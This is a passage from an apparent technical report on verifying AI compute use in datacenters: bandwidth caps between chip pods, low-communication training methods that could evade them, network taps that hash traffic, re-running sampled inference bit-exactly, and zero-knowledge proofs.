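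A probe could measure the current any of these chips draws, but the patterns would probably differ from those of Nvidia chips. The signature check may be easier to adapt than a classifier, because the verifier has to record declared work on each kind of chip anyway. A classifier would also need examples of training, and ideally of disguised training, on every new chip.

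## Bandwidth limits between groups of chips

Verifiers could use a bandwidth limit to make large training runs impractical, whereas they would use power measurements to detect them. They would divide a datacenter's accelerators into pods and cap the traffic between pods at a level high enough for prompts and answers but far too low for gradients. Each pod could still serve a model to customers, but a training run that needed many pods would spend almost all its time waiting for the network. Verifiers would need to measure only how much data crosses each pod's boundary, so the operator could encrypt all of it.

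### From export rules to capped pods

The idea comes from work on export controls. In January 2024, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published a working paper on hardware features that could exempt some chips from US export restrictions, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper introduced the "fixed set", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as a pod of AI chips that can connect only to each other, with limited bandwidth to the outside.

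Chips already in use don't have this feature, so Scher and Thiergart proposed putting the limit in the networking equipment. A switch on each pod's outside connection would have a slow setting of about 1 megabit per second (Mbps) and a normal setting of about 400 gigabits per second (Gbps). The setting in use would be visible to inspectors and cameras. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden connections, since a radio link as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart suggested enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage to block radio signals.

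Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference between training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradient is 1.34 terabytes. Each copy of the model has to send that much and receive the same amount at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is:

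2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

For inference, they assume a pod of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

They round these figures to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, so training needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth. The estimate is rough, but the gap is so large that even a large error wouldn't close it.

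Scher and Thiergart had found an even larger gap, about 1.5 million-fold, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with pods of 128 GPUs. They didn't base their cap on it, because an operator trying to evade the cap would use low-communication training. They assumed this could make synchronization 100 times less frequent and compress each exchange 100-fold, reducing traffic from 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to about 13 megabytes per second (MB/s). A cap of 1 Mbps, or 0.125 MB/s, would still slow the run about a hundredfold while leaving room for the 0.085 MB/s that they estimate a pod needs for text inference.

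An operator could also put different layers of a model in different pods, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The pods would then exchange activations, the intermediate results for each token, which are much smaller than gradients. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 pods train a very deep model this way and compress the activations 100-fold. Under the cap, they could process only 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate at which Meta trained Llama.

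A cap this low also slows legitimate work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 Mbps would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow the fast setting briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also use this window to synchronize a training run, but at ten seconds per step they would synchronize only once every 17,000 steps, while low-communication methods typically do so at least every few hundred.

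### A prototype on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a small version. They connected two Microsoft cloud servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, by 100 Gbps Ethernet. Every 15 seconds, a program on each server recorded how much data the server had sent and received. They then trained two language models across both servers and compared the traffic with traffic from three kinds of inference.

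| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Answering in text | About 0.01 MB/s |

Video generation also stayed below 1 MB/s. The researchers set the monitor to alert if traffic exceeded 1 MB/s or a server sent more than 2 GB in an hour. They also propose 1 MB/s as a hard limit, which would have made the ordinary training runs at least 2,000 times slower.

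In the DiLoCo test, the two servers trained an 8-billion-weight model and synchronized only every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because each synchronization caused a spike in traffic far above any level seen during inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the monitor "trivially spoofable" because it is software running on the operator's own machines. It can miss bursts between readings, and it watched only the connections used in the test. They add that a real datacenter would have many more GPUs per model and more complicated traffic. A cap wouldn't stop training inside a single pod, and it might not stop methods that update only a small fraction of the weights. It also leaves a gap for reinforcement learning, since generating rollouts needs little traffic between pods.

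The inference tests were also easy to run within the bandwidth limit, because the text model ran entirely on one server and the link carried little besides requests and answers. The researchers say they did not account for optimizations such as KV caching.

The engineering firm Amodo worked on the hardware at about the same time. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, its 2026 prototype limits the bandwidth of individual server trays with data processing units, which are network cards that have their own processors. This limit is harder to bypass than one set by a program on the server, because the operator's software doesn't have to control the card. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the operator hadn't altered the card or run another cable around it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think simple software limits would take a couple of person-weeks to install, so an operator could voluntarily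 adopt those first and add the hardware later.

### How far low-communication training has come

Whether caps keep working depends mainly on how little data machines need to exchange to train a large model. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each group of machines has a full copy of the model and trains it separately for some number of steps, H. The groups then combine their progress:

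Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θₘ)

Here M is the number of groups, θ_start is the weights they all started with, and θₘ is group m's weights after H steps. The software updates θ_start using Δ as the gradient, and all the groups continue from the result. Each exchange is as large as in ordinary training, but it happens once every H steps instead of every step.

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, also removes the spikes by dividing the weights into fragments and sending one at a time while the machines keep training. A streaming run might not have triggered the prototype's alerts. With four bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight model's update would be 4 gigabytes. Spread over two hours, that would average about 0.6 MB/s and stay within the limit of 2 gigabytes per hour. If each step took ten seconds, the servers would synchronize every 720 steps, not much less often than in the test. The same limit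 would still obstruct larger runs, because a 100-billion-weight model could synchronize only every 9,000 steps.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method in which the groups no longer have to keep pace with each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, combines them and sends back the result. A slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others, and the groups can use different hardware. In one test, eight groups ran on two generations of TPU, and the slowest was naturally 18 percent behind the fastest. The resulting model was about as good as one trained with full synchronization.

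The Google team then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across four US regions. Training ran at about the same speed as when all eight groups were in one datacenter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the link speed as 2 to 5 Gbps. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower, although the team notes that a serious large-scale effort would have reserved more bandwidth in advance.

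The team also simulated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-weight model would need between two datacenters, assuming one-second steps and chips that compute 90 percent of the time.

| Method | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 104 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.7 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, four bits per number | 0.43 Gbps |

The figure in the last row is about 240 times lower than the one in the first. A similar reduction would narrow the 100,000-fold gap for DeepSeek-R1 to about 400-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart thought was probably possible would narrow it to about 10-fold, which leaves little room for images or for errors in the estimate. Compression may be close to its limit for now. In Google's tests on a smaller model, compressing from 16 bits to four raised the prediction error by only 0.09 percent, but compressing to two raised it by 32 percent.

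It is less clear how well these methods work for the largest models. Google's 9-billion-weight model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that, for the same amount of computing, DiLoCo's results get worse as the number of groups or the number of steps between exchanges increases. Google saw slightly worse results with 16 groups on a 2-billion-weight model. It expects larger models and more data to reduce this drop, and reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as scale increases.

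Smaller pods would make an operator split training across more groups of chips, and DiLoCo is weakest when there are many groups. The 2,000-accelerator training run from the first section would need 28 pods of 72 chips, which is more groups than Google tested, and a frontier run could need hundreds. A limit on pod size may therefore be as important as the limit on bandwidth.

Researchers are still reducing the traffic that training requires between groups of chips. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization with approximate mixing, for use over slow consumer-grade connections. *LACCO* (2026) overlaps communication with local training. A verifier could respond by lowering the bandwidth cap, but not below what inference needs.

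### Lucid Computing's random router

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines a much looser cap with a second obstacle. Each pod would be a rack of 72 GPUs with an outside connection of 1 Gbps in each direction, or about 14 Mbps per GPU. This is 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. The cap leaves room for newer chips that could read 450,000 tokens per second in one pod, and for image-heavy prompts, which could need 30 to 60 MB/s of the 125 MB/s available.

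The other obstacle is a router that sends each incoming request to one of at least 100 pods at random. Pods could receive data only through this router, so an operator who wanted to pass activations from one pod to a specific other pod would have to keep resending them until they reached it by chance.

Lucid designed this limit to stop training of models much larger than today's. It assumes the largest current models have about 6 trillion weights, and considers an operator who secretly trains one with 60 trillion. Even in a compact format, the weights and other data needed to train it would take up 480 terabytes. A pod has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, or 30.5 terabytes including slower memory. One copy of the model would therefore have to span at least 16 pods, and DiLoCo wouldn't reduce the traffic among them.

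Lucid estimates the slowdown from pipeline parallelism as:

slowdown ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β)

Without the limits, a pod could process τ = 12,000 tokens per second. The model has S = 16 stages, one per pod, and each token crosses the 15 boundaries between them twice, once forward and once backward. Each crossing sends b = 8,000 bytes after fourfold compression. Only f = 1/16 of the pods can use any given piece of data, and the bandwidth cap is β = 125 million bytes per second. These values give a slowdown of about 370 times, and Lucid's main claim is a slowdown of at least 350 times.

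There are several reasons for caution. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Claude, an AI system, generated the estimates. Nobody has yet built the design or tried to break it, although Lucid says it is working on a proof of concept.

Lucid also notes that an operator who could choose which pods share a router could get around it by putting all the pods for one stage behind the same one. Every random destination would then be correct, and the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25. To prevent this, Lucid proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle the assignments regularly.

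Smaller models are a more basic problem. The 100-billion-weight model from the first section needs 1.6 terabytes for training, so every pod could hold a full copy and the pods could use DiLoCo. At four bits per weight, each pod would send and receive 50 gigabytes per exchange. The table shows the effect of the three proposed caps, assuming that each group of chips has enough memory for the model, the pods synchronize every 100 steps, each step takes ten seconds, and the exchange runs in the background.

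| Proposal | Cap in each direction | Time per exchange | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 Mbps | 4.6 days | 400 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s (8 Mbps) | 14 hours | 50 times |
| Lucid Computing | 1 Gbps | 7 minutes | None |

With 500 steps between exchanges, the first two slowdowns would be 80 and 10 times.

Lucid acknowledges that its estimates don't cover models that fit in one pod, but says the router and the cap would still keep such a run from using many pods efficiently. Its own formula suggests otherwise. In DiLoCo, every pod needs the same combined update, so a piece of that update is useful wherever the router sends it, which makes f equal to 1 and means the random routing adds no penalty. The pods' own updates could leave as responses, which the router doesn't randomize. At 8 bytes per weight, a pod's fast memory could hold the training data for a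 model of up to 1.7 trillion weights. The cap itself would not prevent a run of that size, but DiLoCo might not work well at that scale, since Google's published experiments are far smaller.

The design would also burden operators. Each pod could only answer requests, so web searches and code execution would have to happen elsewhere. The next message in a conversation would go to a random pod, so the operator couldn't rely on an old KV cache and would have to process the whole conversation again. In the workload that Wang and colleagues tested across two datacenters, the machines would have to process about ten times as many tokens.

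### KV caches exceed the caps

All three proposals assume that a pod doing inference exchanges little more than prompts and answers with the outside. If prefill and decode happen in different pods, the KV cache must also pass between them. *Prefill-as-a-Service*, the paper on Moonshot's split serving, reports that groups of eight H200s reading 32,000-token prompts produced between 2.59 and 59.93 Gbps of KV cache, depending on the model. That is 0.32 to 7.5 Gbps per GPU, compared with Lucid's cap of about 14 Mbps.

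| Source of the KV cache | Gbps per GPU | Multiple of Lucid's cap |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, 1,000-token prompts | 0.10 | 7 |
| Ring-2.5-1T, 32,000-token prompts | 0.32 | 23 |
| Moonshot's case study, average | 0.41 | 29 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, 32,000-token prompts | 7.5 | 540 |

The first row is the lowest rate that the researchers measured for any model and prompt length, and it is still well over the cap. At the other extreme, a group of eight GPUs running MiniMax sends 7.5 GB/s, more than the 2 to 3 GB/s of training traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype. The prototype used different hardware, however, and had only two GPUs per server. Its traffic per GPU was higher, at 1 to 1.5 GB/s compared with about 0.9 GB/s for MiniMax.

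Raising the cap to accommodate the caches would defeat its purpose. At the average rate in Moonshot's case study, a pod of 72 GPUs would need about 29 Gbps. At that speed, it could send the 100-billion-weight model's entire uncompressed gradient in 55 seconds. If each step took ten seconds, an operator could keep the chips busy by synchronizing once every six steps.

The simplest remedy is to require prefill and decode to stay in the same pod, where the links are fast and the cap doesn't apply. Lucid's design already assumes this. Operators could still split the two phases within a rack, but they could not put them in separate datacenters. In Moonshot's case study, using separate datacenters gave about 15 percent more throughput for the same money, and a government might accept losing that gain in exchange for an agreement.

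The rule would restrict systems more if they use different vendors' chips for the two phases, since those chips are usually in separate machines. The verifier could define the pod to include both. Moonshot's case study used 96 GPUs in total, fewer than the 128 in one of Scher and Thiergart's pods. If the two halves were in different buildings, inspectors would also have to make sure the link between them connected to nothing else.

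The larger a pod is, the easier it is to train a model inside it. With the accelerators from the first section, a pod of 128 would take 3.7 years to complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run. A pod built around the 512-GPU prefill cluster that the Moonshot researchers describe could complete it in about 11 months using only its prefill GPUs.

The verifier could also allow fast traffic in only one direction. A fast link from prefill pods to decode pods and a slow one back would let the caches through but still delay training, because gradients have to travel both ways. An optical fiber with a transmitter at only one end would physically enforce the one-way fast link.

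A one-way link would give operators less flexibility. When bandwidth is plentiful, Moonshot's scheduler can copy stored caches between clusters in either direction, so that neither has to recompute text the other has already processed. The direction of the link would also have to change whenever a pod switched between prefill and decode. Distillation could still work over a one-way link, since prefill pods could stream a large model's predictions to decode pods that train a smaller one. None of the three proposals tests a one-way limit, so it is hard to say how much protection it would add.

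If an operator needs fast links in both directions, the verifier has to determine what data they carry, and transfer sizes can't prove that. A network tap that records the content could support a stronger check, but it would sacrifice the privacy that makes bandwidth limits attractive. It would also have to be in the right place. Cankaya notes that a tap at one level of a datacenter's internal network can miss traffic that stays at lower levels. A device that only limits bandwidth can miss the same traffic.

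## Recording traffic at the datacenter's edge and re-running samples

A network tap can record what a link carries without showing it to the verifier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a datacenter and the outside world. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the operator has to produce the data behind it and show which computation it came from.

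In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a complete verification scheme that includes these taps. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes in it.

### From declaration to verdict

An ordinary customer request would go through the scheme like this:

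1. The prompt enters through a tapped link and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes the data in fixed groups of packets, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier over a fiber, and the prover gets an identical copy. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap sends no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
3. The prover stores the original data and writes a manifest, which lists the prompts, answers and file transfers that each range of hashes covers. This is its declaration.
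4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover puts the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own datacenter, along with the model's weights and settings.
5. Computers in the facility confirm that the data gives the recorded hashes. They then re-run the computation and compare the result with what left the building.
6. The facility releases a short verdict to both sides.

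If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a false claim, a wrong setting or a technical fault. Cankaya leaves open how to investigate such cases, partly because that is a political question.

The taps would sit just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. If links further inside stay encrypted, the operator has to keep the keys too. Inspectors also have to guard the doors, as they did at missile factories, because someone could carry a disk out of the building.

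### How hashes keep the data secret

As with Shavit's snapshots, the hashes commit the prover to its original data. Nobody can practically recover that data from a hash, so the verifier learns only that some data passed at a certain time.

The verifier could still try to guess a packet's contents from its hash. Chat services often send each token in its own packet, and a model typically has about 200,000 possible tokens. If everything else in the packet is predictable, the verifier can hash all 200,000 versions in advance and look up each hash it receives.

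Longer packets prevent a verifier from recovering the text by hashing possible token sequences until one matches. Cankaya and colleagues consider a verifier with a Bitcoin-mining chip, which can compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the chip could try every six-token sequence and about half of the seven-token sequences in that time. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing around 100 packets together.

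### Watching each other's devices

Unlike attestation, the tap scheme has no chip that both sides must trust, because each side can check what the other's devices send out.

The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. This processor handles the prover's unencrypted data, so the prover needs to be sure that it sends out only hashes. The outgoing fiber therefore passes through an optical splitter, which gives the prover a copy of the outgoing light. The prover uses this copy to compare the hashes with ones it computes from its own data. In the simplest kind of splitter, the glass cores of two fibers are fused together so that some of the light crosses over. A splitter contains no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

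A dishonest processor could still vary the timing or color of the light. To prevent this, the prover adds a device that resends the hashes as a new signal at regular intervals. The verifier doesn't trust that device, so a second splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the verifier's equipment, which confirms that the hashes haven't changed.

The sealed facility uses the same principle. It contains at least three computer systems from different supply chains. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All three receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves until their outputs agree.

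These trusted computers can be simple and slow, because each can send the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator. The accelerator receives the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, so even a rigged one couldn't fake a match.

A leak from the facility would be especially serious because the verifier's computers process model weights and customers' data there. Cankaya suggests the facility could be as small as three racks, which would make it practical to guard much more closely than the rest of the site.

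### Traffic, storage and cost

Ordinary inference produces surprisingly little edge traffic. In an earlier research note on taps, Cankaya works through an example of 32 servers with 256 Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs. It uses figures from DeepSeek, whose decode servers each write about 14,800 tokens per second. With six servers for prefill and 26 for decode, the group writes 385,000 tokens per second. Streaming services wrap each token in about 250 bytes of text, so the traffic is:

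385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 Gbps

A site with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 Gbps. To allow for other traffic, the cost estimate assumes 100 times as much. About 150 FPGAs (chips with reprogrammable circuits) and 300 optical transceivers could handle that:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 datacenter cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts for the taps would add roughly 0.01 percent to that. Installation, guards and the sealed facility would cost extra.

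Storage costs more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes for each year of operation. They estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the site. Most of that data is packaging that the operator could reconstruct. Storing only the tokens, at four bytes each, would take about 25 petabytes.

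The tap was still a design in April 2026. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated it in software at about 39 Mbps, whereas a typical edge link carries 100 Gbps. Most of the parts exist separately. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to record its network traffic, and an FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash around 400 Gbps with an eighth of its circuits. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Amodo, which worked on hardware for bandwidth limits, is also researching taps.

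### What a random sample can show

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The same number of checks is enough for a small site or a huge one.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how well the scheme would detect training across several sites. Suppose a site with 200,000 GPUs secretly takes part in a DiLoCo run for the 100-billion-weight model, with the schedule assumed in the previous section. It sends out 50 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds, an average of 0.4 Gbps, hidden in 600 Gbps of other traffic. If the operator labels the training traffic as customer answers, the re-run won't reproduce it. A verifier who checks 3,000 random pieces of each day's traffic has about an 86 percent chance per day of picking at least one piece that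 contains training traffic.

The chance depends on how much other traffic there is, and it falls to about 2 percent a day if the total is 100 times larger. Two open questions in the overview are what edge traffic actually consists of and how far operators could be required to account for all the administrative sessions, file transfers and logs that leave their servers.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps would not stop a training run within one building, but the taps would make its results hard to use elsewhere. If the operator sent the new weights to another site, the taps would record the transfer. If it used the new model to serve customers, the answers wouldn't match a re-run of the declared model.

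### Why a re-run gives different results

This assumes that an honest operator's output will match the re-run, and often it doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A GPU splits each long sum into parts, and the order in which it adds them depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (how many requests it processes together). Different orders can give slightly different results. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, although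 it was set to always choose the most likely token.

Changing the chip makes this worse. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different tokens on at least two of the GPUs.

### Allowing for small differences

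Karvonen and colleagues accept that outputs will differ slightly and measure by how much. When a model writes, it gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. If the prover records the seed that generated the noise, the verifier can recreate the noise exactly, so an honest record can differ from the verifier's re-run only because of rounding.

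The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer again. For each token, it calculates:

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_p + T × g_p)

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The token the verifier would have chosen is marked v, and the one in the prover's record is marked p. When the two tokens match, as they did more than 98 percent of the time, δ is zero. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with the range for honest machines.

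This method detected a model with weights secretly compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Compressing the KV cache to 8 bits was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In a second version of the method, the prover also saves small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights. The fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but they don't prove that the model wrote it.

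In tests on a mixture of A100s and H200s, the method worked almost as well as before for two 8-billion-weight models. But it could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a temperature 0.1 too high, in a 30-billion-weight model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

Tolerating any difference leaves a determined prover some room to hide information in its answers, so later work has aimed for exact matches.

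### Reproducing every bit

Much of the apparent randomness is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave identical results if the GPU type, software, weights, batch size and division of the model among chips stayed the same. The exception was some software for compressed models, which lets parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Only the batch size changes during normal service, so the operator would need to log just that one extra number for each pass through the model. If prefill and decode share a batch, the operator would also have to log each request's phase and length.

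The re-run doesn't necessarily need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates a GPU's rounding step by step. For the main components of a 4-billion-weight model, its results matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit, except for one calculation on the H100 with very short inputs. It also reproduced the A100's results for a complete pass through the model.

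Exact matching matters most for catching an operator who adds undeclared requests to a declared batch. The extra requests change the batch size, which usually changes the rounding, but an approximate comparison can't detect such a small change. The table shows Cankaya's results from re-running work on a different generation of GPU. A value near 1 means the false declaration had no more effect than the change of GPU, so the verifier would miss it.

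| False declaration | Effect in prefill | Effect in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Compression format of the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not reported |

The single-pass shortcut that Karvonen and colleagues use also does not reveal the batch size during decode, even on the same type of GPU. The verifier has to reproduce the decode steps to check the batch size.

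Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to re-run 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model with 100 billion active weights. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and imitating the GPU's rounding would require at least ten times as many. If 0.1 percent of records were false, the verifier's estimated chance of catching at least one would be 96 percent, but it would drop to about 5 percent if the prover falsified whole batches, because the 3,200 sequences come from only 50 batches.

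Operators could also change their software so that results vary less. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch, which made repeated runs agree in all 1,336 configurations tested. On an H100 running a 14-billion-weight model, runs with ordinary padded batches agreed only 56 percent of the time. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens quickly, checks them against a re-run with a fixed order of addition, and rolls back if they differ.

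Cooper and colleagues made the layers that do most of the arithmetic add numbers in a fixed order. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, all three types of GPU then produced identical tokens, and in the twelfth only one problem differed. But the attention calculations still varied, so the underlying scores on the H100 matched those on the other GPUs bit for bit only about 10 percent of the time. The method also avoids the tensor cores, the specialized circuits that give these GPUs most of their speed, so operators may not want to use it for everything.

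Software that gives the same output at any batch size makes re-runs easier for the verifier, but it also removes the evidence of undeclared requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on the batch size.

These results are all for inference. Training software uses more calculations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although alternatives exist and some leading developers already prefer them. This unpredictability would also affect Shavit's proposal to re-run parts of a training transcript.

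### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed facility. The prover would produce a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular answer from a particular prompt, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights or the text. Most such systems still reveal the model's architecture, including its number of layers.

The drawback is that proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-weight model. The pass requires about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which the same GPU can do in well under a second.

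Proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (November 2026) compares its own system with zkLLM and a newer one called FlashProve. The times are in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token.

| System | Model | Proving time | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 0.48 to 0.75 | Not yet |
| FlashProve | A larger model that uses some weights per token | 0.56 per active weight | Yes |

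Part of the improvement comes from faster GPUs. At FlashProve's rate, proving a 6,000-token request to a model with 100 billion active weights would take about 340 seconds. The accelerator from the first section could process the request itself in about three seconds, so the proof takes roughly a hundred times as long. That may be practical for random samples. About 12 GPUs could prove 3,000 requests a day, though the real number of GPUs would be higher because FlashProve's rate is for shorter texts.

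The remaining difficulty is that proof systems calculate with integers and don't normally reproduce a GPU's floating-point rounding errors, so the proven result may differ slightly from the answer the customer received. According to the overview, reproducing those errors inside a proof is an open problem. An operator could avoid the mismatch by using the proof's arithmetic to serve customers, but would have to give up its usual software.

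Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports taking 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove the operations it covers for 512 tokens, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. The prover also has to commit to the weights, which takes more than two minutes per billion weights. At 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, proving one training step on 4 million tokens would take about 12 days, so a verifier could check only small pieces of a run.

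### Requests split between two sites

The traffic estimates above assume that only prompts, answers and routine data cross the edge. Cankaya suggests placing taps around pods of a few hundred accelerators, with the KV cache staying inside. In Moonshot's design the cache goes to another datacenter, so it would pass through the taps at both sites. The table shows how much data the operator would have to store to keep a year of traffic if the links ran steadily at these rates.

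| Source of the traffic | Rate | Data per year |
|---|---|---|
| 256 GPUs, answers only | 0.77 Gbps | 3 petabytes |
| Moonshot's case study, 96 GPUs, cache only | 13 Gbps | 51 petabytes |
| 512 prefill GPUs running Ring-2.5-1T | 170 Gbps | 670 petabytes |
| 512 prefill GPUs running MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.8 Tbps | 15,000 petabytes |

Hashing this much data is feasible, since about ten FPGAs could handle even the last row, but storing it is a problem. Data from the 512 GPUs in the last row would need 12 times as much storage as Cankaya and colleagues' upper estimate for 100,000 GPUs. Even the 96 GPUs in the case study would need about €900,000 of hard drives.

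The operator could instead delete the cache and recompute it from the prompt when the verifier asks. This works only if the recomputed cache is identical, because a single wrong bit changes the hash. The operator would need a log of the batch sizes and either the same type of GPU or an exact imitation of one. If the decode site had reused an old cache, the operator would also have to recreate the earlier turns of the conversation under their original conditions.

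Keeping the traffic for less time would also reduce the storage needed. If the verifier had to choose its samples within a day, the figure in the last row would fall to about 41 petabytes, but the verifier could no longer re-examine older traffic when it had better software or new suspicions.

Keeping the cache for the sampled requests would also let the facility check each half separately. It would re-run the prompt to see whether it produces the recorded cache, then start from that cache to see whether it produces the recorded answer. Matching hashes at the two edges would show that the second site received exactly what the first one sent, but both taps would have to group packets the same way for the hashes to match.

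Prefill and decode may each need a different chip. To check the Moonshot case study, the facility would need H200s for prefill and H20s for decode, or programs that imitate both. To check the system that combines AMD GPUs with Cerebras processors, it would need both vendors' hardware or programs that imitate it. The facility wouldn't have to trust these chips, but it would have to obtain them and keep up with every new combination that operators adopt.

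The published tests offer little guidance on mixing vendors. Karvonen and colleagues, Cankaya, and Cooper and colleagues all compared different generations of GPU, but only from Nvidia. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that deterministic inference has to stay on one generation of chip. Cankaya expects the imitation method to work for AMD, because other researchers have already measured how some AMD accelerators round. Cooper and colleagues call exact agreement between vendors an open problem. None of these studies re-ran the output of a Google, Huawei or Cerebras chip on a different kind of chip.

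Integer arithmetic might avoid the problem, since integer sums don't depend on the order of addition. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results from a CPU and a GPU for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. It compares the method's speed only with that of an unoptimized version, so it doesn't show whether an operator could serve customers this way at a reasonable cost.

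Split reinforcement learning would be easier to record than split inference. At the 29 gigabytes per hour estimated earlier, the weight updates sent to a rollout site would total only about 250 terabytes a year. To re-run a rollout, the verifier would need to know which version of the weights generated each part, since runs like INTELLECT-3 can change versions in the middle of an answer. If the rollouts' hashes also appeared at the edge of the training site, that would show the rollouts went there. But if the operator generated the rollouts and trained on them in the same building, the rollouts would never cross the edge.

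## Tapping optical links inside the datacenter

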